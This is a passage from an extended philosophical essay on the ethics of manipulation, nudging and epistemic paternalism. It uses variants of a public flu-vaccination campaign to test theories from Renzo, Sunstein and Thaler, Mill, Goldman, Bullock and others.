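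Massimo Renzo's 2025 version avoids this. He argues that manipulators make their target's ability to respond to reasons serve their own ends, rather than switching it off. Renzo applies this to paternalists as well. If I manipulate you so that you achieve something you want, I have made your happiness my end, but I have still imposed that end on you instead of leaving you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

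Renzo's account best explains the woman's complaint. She sensibly tries to avoid serious danger, and the agency gave her a false figure because it knew how that good sense would lead her to act. The account is less helpful for judging how much this matters. Imposing an end that someone already shares looks like a smaller wrong than getting them to work against themselves, and it should take less to outweigh it.

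### Is the real wrong something else?

In 2023 Sophie Gibert rejected all these explanations. She argued that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right that the person has against interference. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) sets out Gibert's examples in order to answer them. A lawyer calls an expert witness who is charming and a family man, hoping to win over the jury. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, so that he takes foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and Gibert notes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Each of the four makes someone's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything even pro tanto wrong.

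Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for arresting him either, although seizing people and locking them up is wrong without a special justification. The natural explanation is that the hostage taker has forfeited his claim against such treatment. Parmer adds that the moral status of tactics in courtrooms and negotiations is disputed, and that where such tactics are acceptable, the conventions of competition may explain why.

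Gibert's view also needs a list of the rights in question. In a case she discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and would have to explain how people can have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

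The dispute makes little difference to version C, because Gibert could condemn a public agency that inflates a death rate for misleading people about a medical risk. It matters more for version B, the pre-booked appointment, if the agency relies on people never getting round to cancelling. Nobody has misled them, so Gibert would ask which of their rights the agency has infringed. Parmer would ask for a justification once it was clear that the agency was manipulating them.

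### When the target is a whole public

Philosophers' examples usually involve one manipulator and one victim. The film has 10 million viewers, so even a slight wrong to each adds up. The benefits add up too, but they come from only some of the viewers misled. If one viewer in a hundred gets the injection because of the exaggeration, the agency has misled the other 9.9 million without that result. The interrogator, by contrast, tricks only the person who knows where the bomb is.

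Adding up the wrongs to individuals may also miss something. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro discuss the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where the main parties drew their support from different ethnic groups. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica secretly amplified a protest movement called "Do So!", which encouraged young people not to vote. The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, later said it had expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbeans to vote as their parents told them. Nix boasted that this swung the election by about 6%, but he was known for exaggerating and nobody can be sure of the effect.

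Pham and colleagues call this "stochastic" manipulation. The message reaches many people, but the plan needs only a few of them to change their behaviour, and it hardly matters which ones. Each voter may lose little autonomy, but the electorate is harmed because it can no longer trust that the result reflects what its members want. They extend the argument to trusted institutions such as the US National Institutes of Health, which let a population act on knowledge that few of its members could acquire alone. In their examples outsiders attacked that trust, whereas an agency that shows version C uses up the public's trust in it through its own actions.

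The lack of a personal relationship makes an agency's manipulation less objectionable in one respect and more so in another. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines neuroscientists who control a man through a chip in his brain. They manipulate him, but it would be odd to call them manipulative people, because they deal with him as an engineer deals with a machine. An agency is in a similar position, and misleading a viewer does not betray a friendship. But the friend in the abuse case at least knew what the woman had decided, and the woman could confront the friend afterwards. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A health agency and its viewers have a relationship of a kind, in which the agency's role is to tell them about health, and the film violates its terms.

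Powerful institutions lack one of the better excuses for manipulation. Children, prisoners and people in subordinate positions sometimes manipulate because they have no other way to get what they need, but a government agency can publish its evidence, brief doctors and buy airtime. Officials who say they are only undoing the work of other manipulators should be careful how they reach that diagnosis, because someone who refuses a vaccine, for example, has not necessarily fallen for propaganda. The writer Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for being too quick to infer manipulation from choices they thought foolish, and saw in this a contempt for poorer people's decisions.

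Manipulating a public also affects what it decides together. Noggle quotes the political theorist Assaf Sharon, who argues that the opinions of manipulated citizens "express no independent will". Suppose that, a year after the film, voters vote on compulsory flu vaccination for care workers. Some will vote yes because of the death rate they remember, and the government will call the result a mandate. Sharon doubts that more public discussion, the usual remedy, would help, because it gives manipulators another opportunity.

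### What a plea of necessity has to show

Manipulating the public could still be justified, and the bomb example shows what a justification might look like. The agency would have to show that it was preventing a grave harm, that no less wrongful method would work, and that it had good evidence the manipulation would succeed. The third condition is easy to overlook because the philosopher who invents the example also decides that the trick succeeds.

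In judging whether version C meets the first condition, the agency can count only the flu deaths that the exaggeration would prevent and an equally vivid but accurate film would not.

Suppose the honest film would bring in 300,000 extra people and version C would bring in 320,000. The exaggeration then adds 20,000 vaccinations, which save ten lives if one vaccination in 2,000 prevents a death. Many readers will think that ten lives are worth a falsehood, but the agency first has to ask whether evening clinics, reminder calls or the openly explained appointment in version B would bring in the same 20,000 people. In an ordinary winter some other method probably could, so version C probably fails this condition.

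A severe epidemic would do more harm, but it would also make the exaggeration less necessary, because the truth would be frightening enough. The remaining defence is that some people may respond only to exaggerated warnings. The agency would need evidence for this, and a rise in the number of viewers who say they are worried would not be enough. To test the claim fairly, the agency would have to show the false film to some people before anyone knew whether it was justified.

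Even if the agency met all three conditions, it would still owe its viewers at least the true figures, as soon as it could safely give them. Unlike the hostage taker, the viewers have not forfeited their claim not to be manipulated, so they still have that claim even when saving lives outweighs it.

### A legal right against manipulation

In the Guardian article *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), Sunstein proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. He argues that many countries already protect people from fraud and deception, but that companies now take people's time and money by other means, such as hiding important terms in the fine print or automatically enrolling customers in a programme that costs money and does them no good. He doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but thinks a rough definition is enough to identify the practices worth regulating.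 In *Preventing Theft* (2025), the epilogue to his book on manipulation, he relies mainly on social norms and reserves the law for the most egregious cases.

The right would mainly bind companies, for the benefit of consumers, investors and workers. A health agency that gives away a vaccine is not an obvious target, so viewers of version C would probably have to rely on the moral objection. Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for needless obstacles, such as long telephone waits for customers who want to cancel a subscription. The agency would still come close to what he wants to stop if it booked 10 million appointments and then made them just as hard to cancel.

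## Does the public's own good justify the influence?

A flu campaign may save the lives of the people it influences, or of others who would have caught flu from them. The agency running it is paternalist only so far as it interferes with people for their own sake. If it asks healthy young adults to get vaccinated so that they don't infect their grandparents, it is not being paternalist and does not have to show that the young adults will be better off.

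Many campaigns aim to benefit both the people they influence and others. Home insulation cuts a household's bills as well as its emissions, and a vaccine can protect both the person who gets it and the people they meet. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, suggest the name "libertarian benevolence" for using defaults and framing to help vulnerable third parties.

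Officials who have two reasons for promoting a vaccine, the recipient's own good and the protection of others, may be tempted to switch between them. If asked whether a healthy 25-year-old gains much from the vaccine, they might say it protects others. If asked why they are playing on that person's fears, they might say it is for the person's own good. They should decide which reason they are relying on for each group, and tell that group. Protecting others is often the stronger reason, but the film in version C would still be exaggerated.

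### Mill's case against paternalism

The classic objection to paternalism comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may interfere with an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He meant this to limit both the pressure of public opinion and the law, so it counts against a campaign to shame people for their diet as well as a ban on what they eat.

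Mill's best argument is that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and they may misapply even the right ones. A flu vaccine may benefit people over 65 in general, but that does not settle whether it is best for a dying man of 80 who wants no more needles.

Mill still allowed people to offer an adult advice and encouragement, and even to press it on someone who had not asked, as long as that person made the final decision. He also limited his principle to adults of ordinary understanding whose conduct affects mainly themselves. He would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman who was drunk on duty. His principle gives less protection to someone who refuses a flu vaccine than to someone who refuses heart medicine, because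 infection puts other people at risk.

Mill was mainly attacking compulsion, and an official can reply that a nudge compels nobody. But the official still has to guess what is good for each person from what is good for most people. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a state does not disrespect individuals by acting without detailed information about them. That may be right, but the official can still be wrong about what is good for a particular person.

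Many liberals distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only with choices that are not properly informed or voluntary, while a hard paternalist also overrides informed, voluntary ones. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) illustrates the difference with Queen Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. A courtier who knocked the cup from her hand would be a soft paternalist, because she does not want to drink poison. Hausman also wonders whether she knows about the poison and drinks it to protect her son. If she does, the courtier would be a hard paternalist, because he would be overriding her decision.

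By this standard, an agency can easily justify correcting a false belief about a vaccine, at least by honest means. *The Duty Against Paternalism* objects that liberals should protect freedom, which even children and animals can have, and that freedom matters even when a person's choice is defective. On that view, officials need more than evidence of muddled thinking to justify interfering.

### The argument for libertarian paternalism

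Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to keep most of what Mill valued while rejecting his confidence in people's choices. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, set out most of the argument, and their book *Nudge* added its best-known phrase. It runs like this:

1. People make predictable mistakes about their own welfare.
2. Someone has to present the options, and the presentation affects what people choose.
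3. A planner can steer people without removing any option, so anyone who disagrees can go their own way.
4. The planner should aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example is the American workplace pension. In one study, 49% of employees initially joined when they had to fill in a form, compared with 86% when the employer enrolled everyone who did not opt out. Thaler and Sunstein think most employees would want the pension if they took time to consider it, and note that most join eventually under either system.

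They also use the word "paternalistic" unusually broadly, for any attempt to influence people's choices for their own benefit. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, even applies it to satellite navigation. In a reply with the same title, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objects that the word means little if it covers every expert people choose to consult. Someone who switches on a satnav has asked for directions, but the public hasn't asked the health agency for advice.

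### Which choices are mistakes?

People make predictable mistakes, but it can be hard to tell which of their choices are mistaken. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug typically wanted about $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

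Infante and colleagues contrast this with households that pay more than they need to for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. Those households have made a mistake by any reasonable standard.

Thaler and Sunstein's evidence that people choose badly for themselves varies in quality. In one study, employees compared the retirement income they could expect from their own portfolio and from their colleagues' median portfolio, without knowing which was which. Only 20% preferred their own. This is good evidence because the employees themselves judged which was better. Thaler and Sunstein also infer from the fact that 61% of Americans were overweight or obese that Americans are not eating the best diet for them. The figure suggests that many would be healthier if they ate differently, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for better health.

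Refusals of a vaccine vary in the same way. A woman who refuses a flu vaccine because she thinks it will give her flu has made a factual mistake, but a man who refuses because he hates needles, knows the dangers and would rather risk a week in bed with flu may have made no mistake.

### What nobody can avoid

Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director who finds that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to benefit them, arrange it randomly, or try to make them as fat as possible. She cannot simply give them what they would have chosen anyway, because that depends on her arrangement. *The Ethics of Behavioural Public Policy* (Lepenies and Małecka, 2019) quotes Sunstein's later claim that it is "pointless" to object to nudging in general, since no government can avoid it.

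One reply to the claim that influence is unavoidable is that this does not justify deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers cannot avoid jostling one another but still may not shove someone on purpose. Critics also object that a planner who intentionally shapes choices replaces other people's judgement with the planner's own, and that this is avoidable. Pedersen (2022) sets out this objection in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* and argues against it.

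The cafeteria director hardly coerces anyone by deciding which food comes first. Some food has to, and most of her customers would probably rather she didn't choose it to harm them. The argument that influence is inevitable works well in her case, but it is much weaker for an opinion campaign, because nobody has to make a film about flu or test twenty letters to find the most persuasive.

A planner can often avoid even a default by requiring people to choose. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is also paternalist, since many people would rather not choose. Requiring a choice may well annoy them, but it does not push them towards either answer. Thaler and Sunstein also suggest some avoidable influence, such as moving the desserts to another part of the cafeteria so that diners have to get up for them.

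### Freedom to refuse

Leaving every option open protects people's freedom, but it may not protect their control over how they decide. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make this objection in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They say someone is "shaping" people's choices when they use flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one option over another.

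Hausman and Welch imagine a government using effective subliminal messages on television to make people brush their teeth. They argue that this could threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than fining drivers who do not wear seat belts, because the driver knows what the law demands and decides to obey it. Hausman and Welch accept shaping of people's choices that nobody can avoid. They also do not object to a cooling-off period after a sale, which gives buyers time to think without pushing them either way.

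Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that nudges leave freedom of choice intact and that people always exercise agency within some arrangement of choices. This answers the worry about freedom better than the worry about control. Employees could join or stay out under both pension systems, yet the default greatly changed how many joined. Thaler and Sunstein think inertia may be the main reason. Employees who stayed in because they never thought about it did not use the freedom that was meant to protect them.

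The freedom to refuse protects people even less when a campaign works on their beliefs or feelings. An employee can leave a pension plan by returning a form, but a viewer of version C has no comparable way to stop dreading flu.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that libertarian paternalism interferes too little. If people are bad at reaching their own goals, she argues, the state should sometimes remove the bad option, for example by banning cigarettes, because a nudge does not help the people who resist it, and they may need the most help. Like defenders of nudging, Conly wants to serve people's own long-term ends, so she also has to know what those ends are. If she is wrong about them, a ban is harder to escape than a nudge.

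Her argument gives little support to engineering opinion. Citizens know when the state has banned something, and can campaign to repeal the ban with their judgement intact. People whom the state has misled about the dangers of smoking are less able to object, even though they can still buy cigarettes.

### Better off by whose judgement?

The standard "as judged by themselves" is meant to stop planners from imposing their own tastes, and it works well for people who already have a goal. Sunstein describes Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad to get his doctor's text messages. Ted wants to quit smoking, and does so when the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets.

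Mary's case is harder. Her employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have preferred that. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so the employer cannot use her judgement to choose between them. Sunstein concedes that whoever sets the default must then make some direct assessment of her welfare.

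Sugden adds that this kind of approval may not last. In another of Sunstein's cases, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines Thomas reading a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery and wishing he had refused. If Thomas's judgement depends on how someone describes the operation, it cannot be used to decide how the doctor should describe it.

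The two also disagree about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden points out that even a minor issue would count, and that the question first told respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He suggests looking at what people do. A betting firm let its 2.7 million online users lock themselves out for a while, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. This is weak evidence too, because gamblers who need to lock themselves out may be unable to bring themselves to do it.

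#### Are there error-free preferences to discover?

A planner might try to avoid the problem by asking what people would choose with full information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues doubt that this question always has an answer. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent in the cafeteria, and a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's tastes but none of his limitations. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from this how much health to give up for the cake. He could also take whichever is more prominent without making an error, so Joe may have no hidden true preference for the planner to find.

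Hausman accepts this criticism and gives up the standard of "as judged by themselves". If people may be equally satisfied whichever way a planner nudges them, their approval is evidence, but not proof, that they are better off. He would instead justify nudges by rules of thumb about what is good for most people. To justify displaying fruit more prominently than chocolate mousse, a planner needs to know only that fruit is healthier, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit. Someone who enjoys mousse could dispute the last claim. Hausman thinks such generalisations are a questionable basis for coercion but good enough for a nudge that people can easily refuse.

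This is the most workable version of the theory, but it requires the planner to judge what is good for people, which the phrase "as judged by themselves" seemed to rule out. Mill's warning about general presumptions applies to that judgment.

In November 2026, Sunstein answered a different set of critics, who complain that nudges are trivial and distract governments from stronger measures (*Nudging and Its Discontents*, Sunstein 2026). He says nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that a person can favour both warnings on cigarettes and high taxes on them. He admires Conly's book and a libertarian critique by Riccardo Rebonato. He also wants research into which nudges help people, for example by lengthening their lives. How long people live doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so this measure is closer to Hausman's standard than to the one in *Nudge*. It would help an agency evaluate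 vaccine appointments, but it cannot settle what people ought to think of a policy when they disagree about how much health is worth.

### When a campaign creates its own approval

In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein considered letting planners pick whatever the majority would choose, but saw that this is circular if the majority's choice depends on the default. The problem is worse when the influence is aimed at attitudes. An employee nudged into a pension can at least check the balance later, but campaigners who cite public approval to justify a campaign meant to produce that approval are judging the campaign by its own result.

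Suppose a government wants to tax sugary drinks for the good of the people who drink them. It runs a campaign, and the share of adults who approve of the tax rises from 30% to 70%. The minister says the public has come to agree.

If we judge the campaign by what people wanted beforehand, the government promoted something that most of them did not want. But they may not have known how much sugar the drinks contain, and the same standard would count against any teaching that changes minds.

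If we judge the campaign by people's later preferences, it succeeded. A drinks company's campaign that cut approval to 10% would have succeeded by the same standard. The standard favours whoever persuades best, by whatever means. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, but he still thinks it matters whether people approve afterwards.

Informed preferences are a better guide, and the government could estimate them. Before the campaign, it could take a random sample of adults, give them the best evidence and arguments on both sides, and let them question experts. If 50% of the sample then approved, good information would account for about half of the 40-point rise, and the minister should find out what produced the rest. If 68% approved, the campaign raised support to about the level good information would have produced, though perhaps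 by worse means. If only 32% approved, the campaign created nearly all the new support by means other than good information.

Someone still has to choose the evidence and decide what comes first. The government could check how much the order matters by giving half the sample the health arguments first and the other half the arguments about cost. Approval of 48% and 52% would suggest a fairly stable informed view. If the figures were 35% and 65%, the public would have no settled informed view for the minister to cite, much as Joe may have no true preference about cake. The government could still argue for the tax, but it could not claim to be only helping people get what they really wanted.

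Even a stable majority in favour of the tax would not show that it was good for the people who still opposed it. Someone who drinks one can of cola a week, and enjoys it, would pay more for very little benefit.

A change of mind is less suspicious if the person can point to something they learned. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who used to talk on his phone while driving, stopped after seeing vivid warnings, and now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings created his approval, but using a phone while driving is dangerous whatever he thinks of it. The minister can rely much less on the approval of someone who was won over to the drinks tax and can say only that everyone seems to support it now.

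### Can honest argument be paternalist?

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving people reasons can be paternalist, when it is motivated by distrust of the other person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to settle. Suppose a woman tells her brother that she wants to work out for herself whether to change careers, and he sends her a new article about it every morning. Even if every article is accurate, she could reasonably feel insulted.

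Tsai thinks such persuasion can be wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, while *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that it can be wrong only because it goes against the person's will. On the latter view, the brother would do nothing wrong if his sister had asked for the articles. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalist, it is epistemic paternalism, since it interferes with someone's inquiry. Mill would have been more tolerant of the brother, since he thought people could press unwanted advice on an adult. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognising that they are rational.

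An agency that sends everyone the balanced summary in version A once need not worry about Tsai's argument. It is writing to 10 million people, so it expresses no particular doubt about any of them, and they can throw the letter away. But even accurate information could be condescending if the agency sent it every week to people who had already declined the vaccine, or only to a neighbourhood whose residents it considered gullible.

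### The pre-booked appointment

Version B, the pre-booked appointment, has a good paternalist justification for some recipients. People who want the vaccine but forget to arrange it are like Luke, and the agency helps them do what they already meant to do. People who have never thought about it are more like Mary, and their later satisfaction would prove little. People who have decided against the vaccine gain nothing and have the small chore of cancelling.

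The agency could ask a random sample of people, without booking them appointments, whether they want the injection. If 60% say yes and 62% of those with a booked appointment attend, the default does little more than carry out what people would choose when asked. If only 35% say yes and 62% still attend, the booking has brought in about 27 more people in every 100. The agency should ask those people why they came before it claims to have served their wishes.

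Under Hausman's approach, the agency could book appointments without this evidence, as long as the vaccine clearly benefits most people in the group and cancelling is easy. The case is therefore stronger for people over 65 than for healthy 25-year-olds. If the main reason for vaccinating the younger group is to protect others, the agency should tell them so in the letter and cannot defend the booking as being for their own good.

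Sunstein and Thaler mention a stricter test by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who would allow paternalism only if a person's judgement is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents serious and irreversible harm. People can cancel the appointment until they are vaccinated, and flu can kill. But forgetting to phone a clinic is not impaired judgement, so version B fails Thompson's test for most recipients. Sunstein and Thaler think the test neglects the unavoidable effects of defaults. The test is probably too strict for an appointment that people can cancel with one text message, though it would be reasonable if cancelling took an hour on the phone.

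If officials later cited high attendance as proof that the public trusts the vaccine, they would be counting as supporters people who never got round to cancelling.

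## May experts withhold evidence so that people believe the truth?

In version D of the flu campaign, the agency withholds a report of side effects. Its motive could be respectable. Suppose its scientists think the report is weak evidence against the vaccine and expect the public to give it far too much weight. If they are right, people who never see the report will have a more accurate view of the vaccine than people who do. Withholding it for that reason would be epistemic paternalism.

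### The judge and the jury

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991. His main example is the widely accepted practice of American judges keeping some relevant evidence from juries, such as a defendant's past crimes or what a witness heard someone else say. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress passed in 1975, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

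People should generally base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. From this, Goldman derived a plausible norm: anyone who controls the evidence that another person uses to make up their mind should share everything relevant that takes almost no effort to provide. The norm is purely epistemic, so it concerns only how well people form their beliefs, not how happy those beliefs make them. Judges often break it by not mentioning an old burglary conviction, though doing so would take only one sentence.

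Goldman thought we should judge such practices by whether they lead people to true beliefs. Jurors who hear about the burglary may convict an innocent person. In a passage quoted in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard 2013), Goldman says the rules protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents keep dangerous toys from children.

According to Dufraimont's *Evidence Law and the Jury*, the usual explanation for these rules is that jurors are untrained and cannot evaluate evidence competently. Another possible explanation, less critical of jurors, is that they find evidence tiring to process. In the mathematical model in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2008), a judge who excludes a weak item gets such jurors to concentrate on a stronger one, and their verdicts become more accurate. The model shows how excluding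 evidence could help, but not how often it does.

Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that the jurors' better beliefs mainly benefit defendants. The court therefore has a strong reason to interfere that is independent of the jurors' own good.

### Ahlstrom-Vij's defence

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives the fullest defence of the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people are prone to bias and overrate their own reasoning. They can see why others should take advice or use an aid to clear thinking, but they doubt that they need it themselves. If so, offering help will often achieve little, and others are sometimes justified in interfering without asking.

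According to Ahlstrom-Vij, the interference is justified if two conditions are met. The first is a burden of proof. Jackson (2020) explains in *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology* that whoever interferes must have good reason to believe that nobody will end up epistemically worse off and that at least one person will end up better off. This condition is demanding for an agency with 10 million readers.

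The other condition is that the remaining reasons, such as welfare or justice, favour interfering or are at least neutral. Ahlstrom-Vij calls this alignment. He prefers it to weighing gains in knowledge against other losses, because it is often unclear how to compare the two. He imagines a government that controls the news media and schools so completely that it can remove every misleading item. Its citizens might be very well informed, but there would still be strong reasons not to give any government that much power.

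The American philosopher Thomas Scanlon objected that this sort of protection threatens autonomy. According to Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the whole purpose of these practices is to help people form informed beliefs and desires. That is a fair description of a good jury trial, but it is harder to apply to the readers in version D, who will decide whether to have an injection without knowing that the report exists.

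### Authority over one's own inquiry

Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that there are two possible reasons why improving people's beliefs matters, and that neither adequately supports the paternalist's case.

One possible justification for withholding evidence is that more accurate beliefs make people's lives go better. On this view, hiding evidence is ordinary paternalism, and there is no principled reason to interfere only in ways that bring people closer to the truth. Bullock's examples include American officials who exaggerated the harms of drugs, for instance by claiming that crack cocaine is instantly addictive. If those falsehoods had kept people off drugs and improved their lives, the same justification would have supported telling people those falsehoods.

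The other answer is that true belief is valuable in itself. Bullock imagines someone who secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person, who learns quantum mechanics without noticing. The sleeper has no interest in the subject and is no better off for knowing it. Bullock thinks the sleeper could rightly complain, even if they had wanted to learn physics. People have what she calls personal sovereignty, a claim to decide whether anyone interferes with them in matters that mainly concern themselves, and a little extra knowledge seems too small a benefit to outweigh that claim.

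Defenders of epistemic paternalism had mostly answered a different objection, based on the ideal of relying on nobody else for one's knowledge. Nobody can live up to that ideal, and it is not very attractive. But a patient who depends on a doctor for almost everything they know about their heart can still object if the doctor hides a test result. Bullock adds that this second objection always counts against interfering, so Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition is never met and the paternalist has to weigh reasons after all.

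A health agency could accept the first of Bullock's answers, since it values true beliefs mainly because they protect people's health. But it could then no longer defend version D by saying that this version only brings people closer to the truth. If health is what matters, the exaggerated film in version C has the same kind of justification whenever it saves as many lives.

Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, replies to Bullock that interfering with someone can be justified if it makes them more autonomous. Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes that the CIA was behind the 9/11 attacks, and she has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject. Mary shows her the evidence against this belief anyway. Sarah's life may be more miserable afterwards, but Croce thinks she is better able to direct it. The example is persuasive, but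 Mary gives Sarah evidence, whereas version D takes evidence away. In another of Croce's cases, Kate removes personal details from job applications because her colleague is biased against women. As Croce notes, the applicants' right to a fair assessment may be enough to justify this, whether or not it improves the colleague's beliefs.

### Hiding uncertain dangers

Grill and Hansson (2005), in *Epistemic paternalism in public health*, set aside absolute rights and compare the consequences of withholding information with those of making it available. This is the approach most favourable to secrecy. They were responding to Bill Durodié, a critic of a planned European database of chemical safety tests, who feared that constant news of uncertain risks would make people anxious and turn them against new technology. His worry is a natural argument for secrecy, though he did not openly call for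 it.

Grill and Hansson distinguish between telling people something and letting them find it. If tap water becomes undrinkable, everyone who uses it should be told. If a contaminant rises slightly but stays far below the level of concern, it may be enough to publish the figures where people can look them up. Version D would be much easier to defend if the agency left the report out of its letter but published it on its website and told readers where to find it.

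Accurate information can mislead. Some people think that irradiated food becomes radioactive, so they will draw the wrong conclusion if they learn that a spice has been irradiated. Grill and Hansson would explain irradiation to them instead of hiding it. Officials cannot predict every misunderstanding, and people who suspect that information has been withheld may assume that it is important.

There is little evidence on whether disclosing chemical risks causes anxiety. Durodié cited an experiment in which people smelled an odour while breathing air with added carbon dioxide, which gave them symptoms. They later got symptoms from the odour alone, and the effect was stronger in those who had first read a leaflet about chemical pollution. Grill and Hansson object that the leaflet made sweeping claims about chemicals in general, unlike a database entry about one substance. They think secrecy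 would probably cause more anxiety than openness, but they admit the psychological effects are largely unknown.

They are more convincing about decisions. An uncertain risk may still be large, and the dangers of tobacco and asbestos were once uncertain. Evidence that a chemical has harmed rats gives a cautious shopper a reason to choose something else and a voter a reason to ask what the regulator is doing, but neither can act on it if scientists withhold it.

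Openness sometimes causes false alarms. In 1974 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that gene splicing might be hazardous, and scientists later agreed that the hazards were not real. Grill and Hansson still think it was right to warn people, because nobody could have known at the time whether the hazards were real.

They conclude that withholding uncertain health information may defeat its own purpose, depending partly on whether people discover or suspect it. Perfect secrecy would prevent suspicion, but the authorities would have to stop scientists from publishing their results or answering journalists' questions, which would also slow research.

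### Why a courtroom is different

The philosopher Stephen John has questioned whether scientists always owe the public openness or even sincerity. A defender of version D might make the more modest claim that the agency is only doing what judges do every day. But judges work under conditions that rarely hold for public campaigns.

The rules of evidence are published, so anyone can learn what kinds of evidence juries don't hear. Lawyers on both sides can argue over what the judge leaves out, and an appeal court can review the judge's decision. Bernal and Axtell suggest that people who accept the role of juror also accept these restrictions. Jurors can look up whatever they like after the trial. Nobody who receives the letter in version D has accepted such a role, and there is no opposing lawyer who knows what it leaves out.

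A jury also has a narrow question to answer, while the questions that interest members of the public keep changing. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that courts may restrict evidence but doubts that the practice extends far beyond them. He imagines a well-read library visitor who hides an unreliable book on the Vietnam War from a stranger looking for one on the subject. Hiding it might help her, but she might become curious about wartime Saigon or the battles her father fought in, and the book might have been a good place to start. The visitor would do better to ask her what she wants to know.

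A judge can be wrong about what needs correcting. Jackson argues that two people can sometimes weigh the same evidence differently and both be reasonable. Jurors who disagree with the judge may have thought of an explanation the judge missed, such as that the butler did it. Jurors who make an arithmetic mistake or dislike the defendant's race are not being reasonable, but anyone who hides evidence has to know which kind of disagreement they are preventing.

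### Mustard, Peacock and the spillover

In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi (2025) argues that hiding evidence is hard to do well, even if people have no special claim to control their own inquiry. What a piece of evidence shows depends on what else a person knows, so hiding it to correct one belief can damage another. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover.

In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth murdered Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Some evidence points to Scarlett, who had been through a bitter divorce from Green and was seen leaving the mansion that evening. Mustard has weighed all this correctly. He wants to convince Peacock, but she already knows about the divorce and would make too much of it. So he tells her about the fingerprints, the motive and the missing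 alibi, but not that Scarlett was seen leaving. Peacock concludes that Wadsworth did it.

Unknown to Mustard, Peacock also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts due soon. If Peacock had heard about Scarlett leaving the mansion, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Mustard has given Peacock a true belief about the murder but prevented her from forming one about the fraud. In Joshi's example, Peacock therefore never alerts the authorities, and they convict the innocent Mrs White. Joshi holds Mustard partly responsible.

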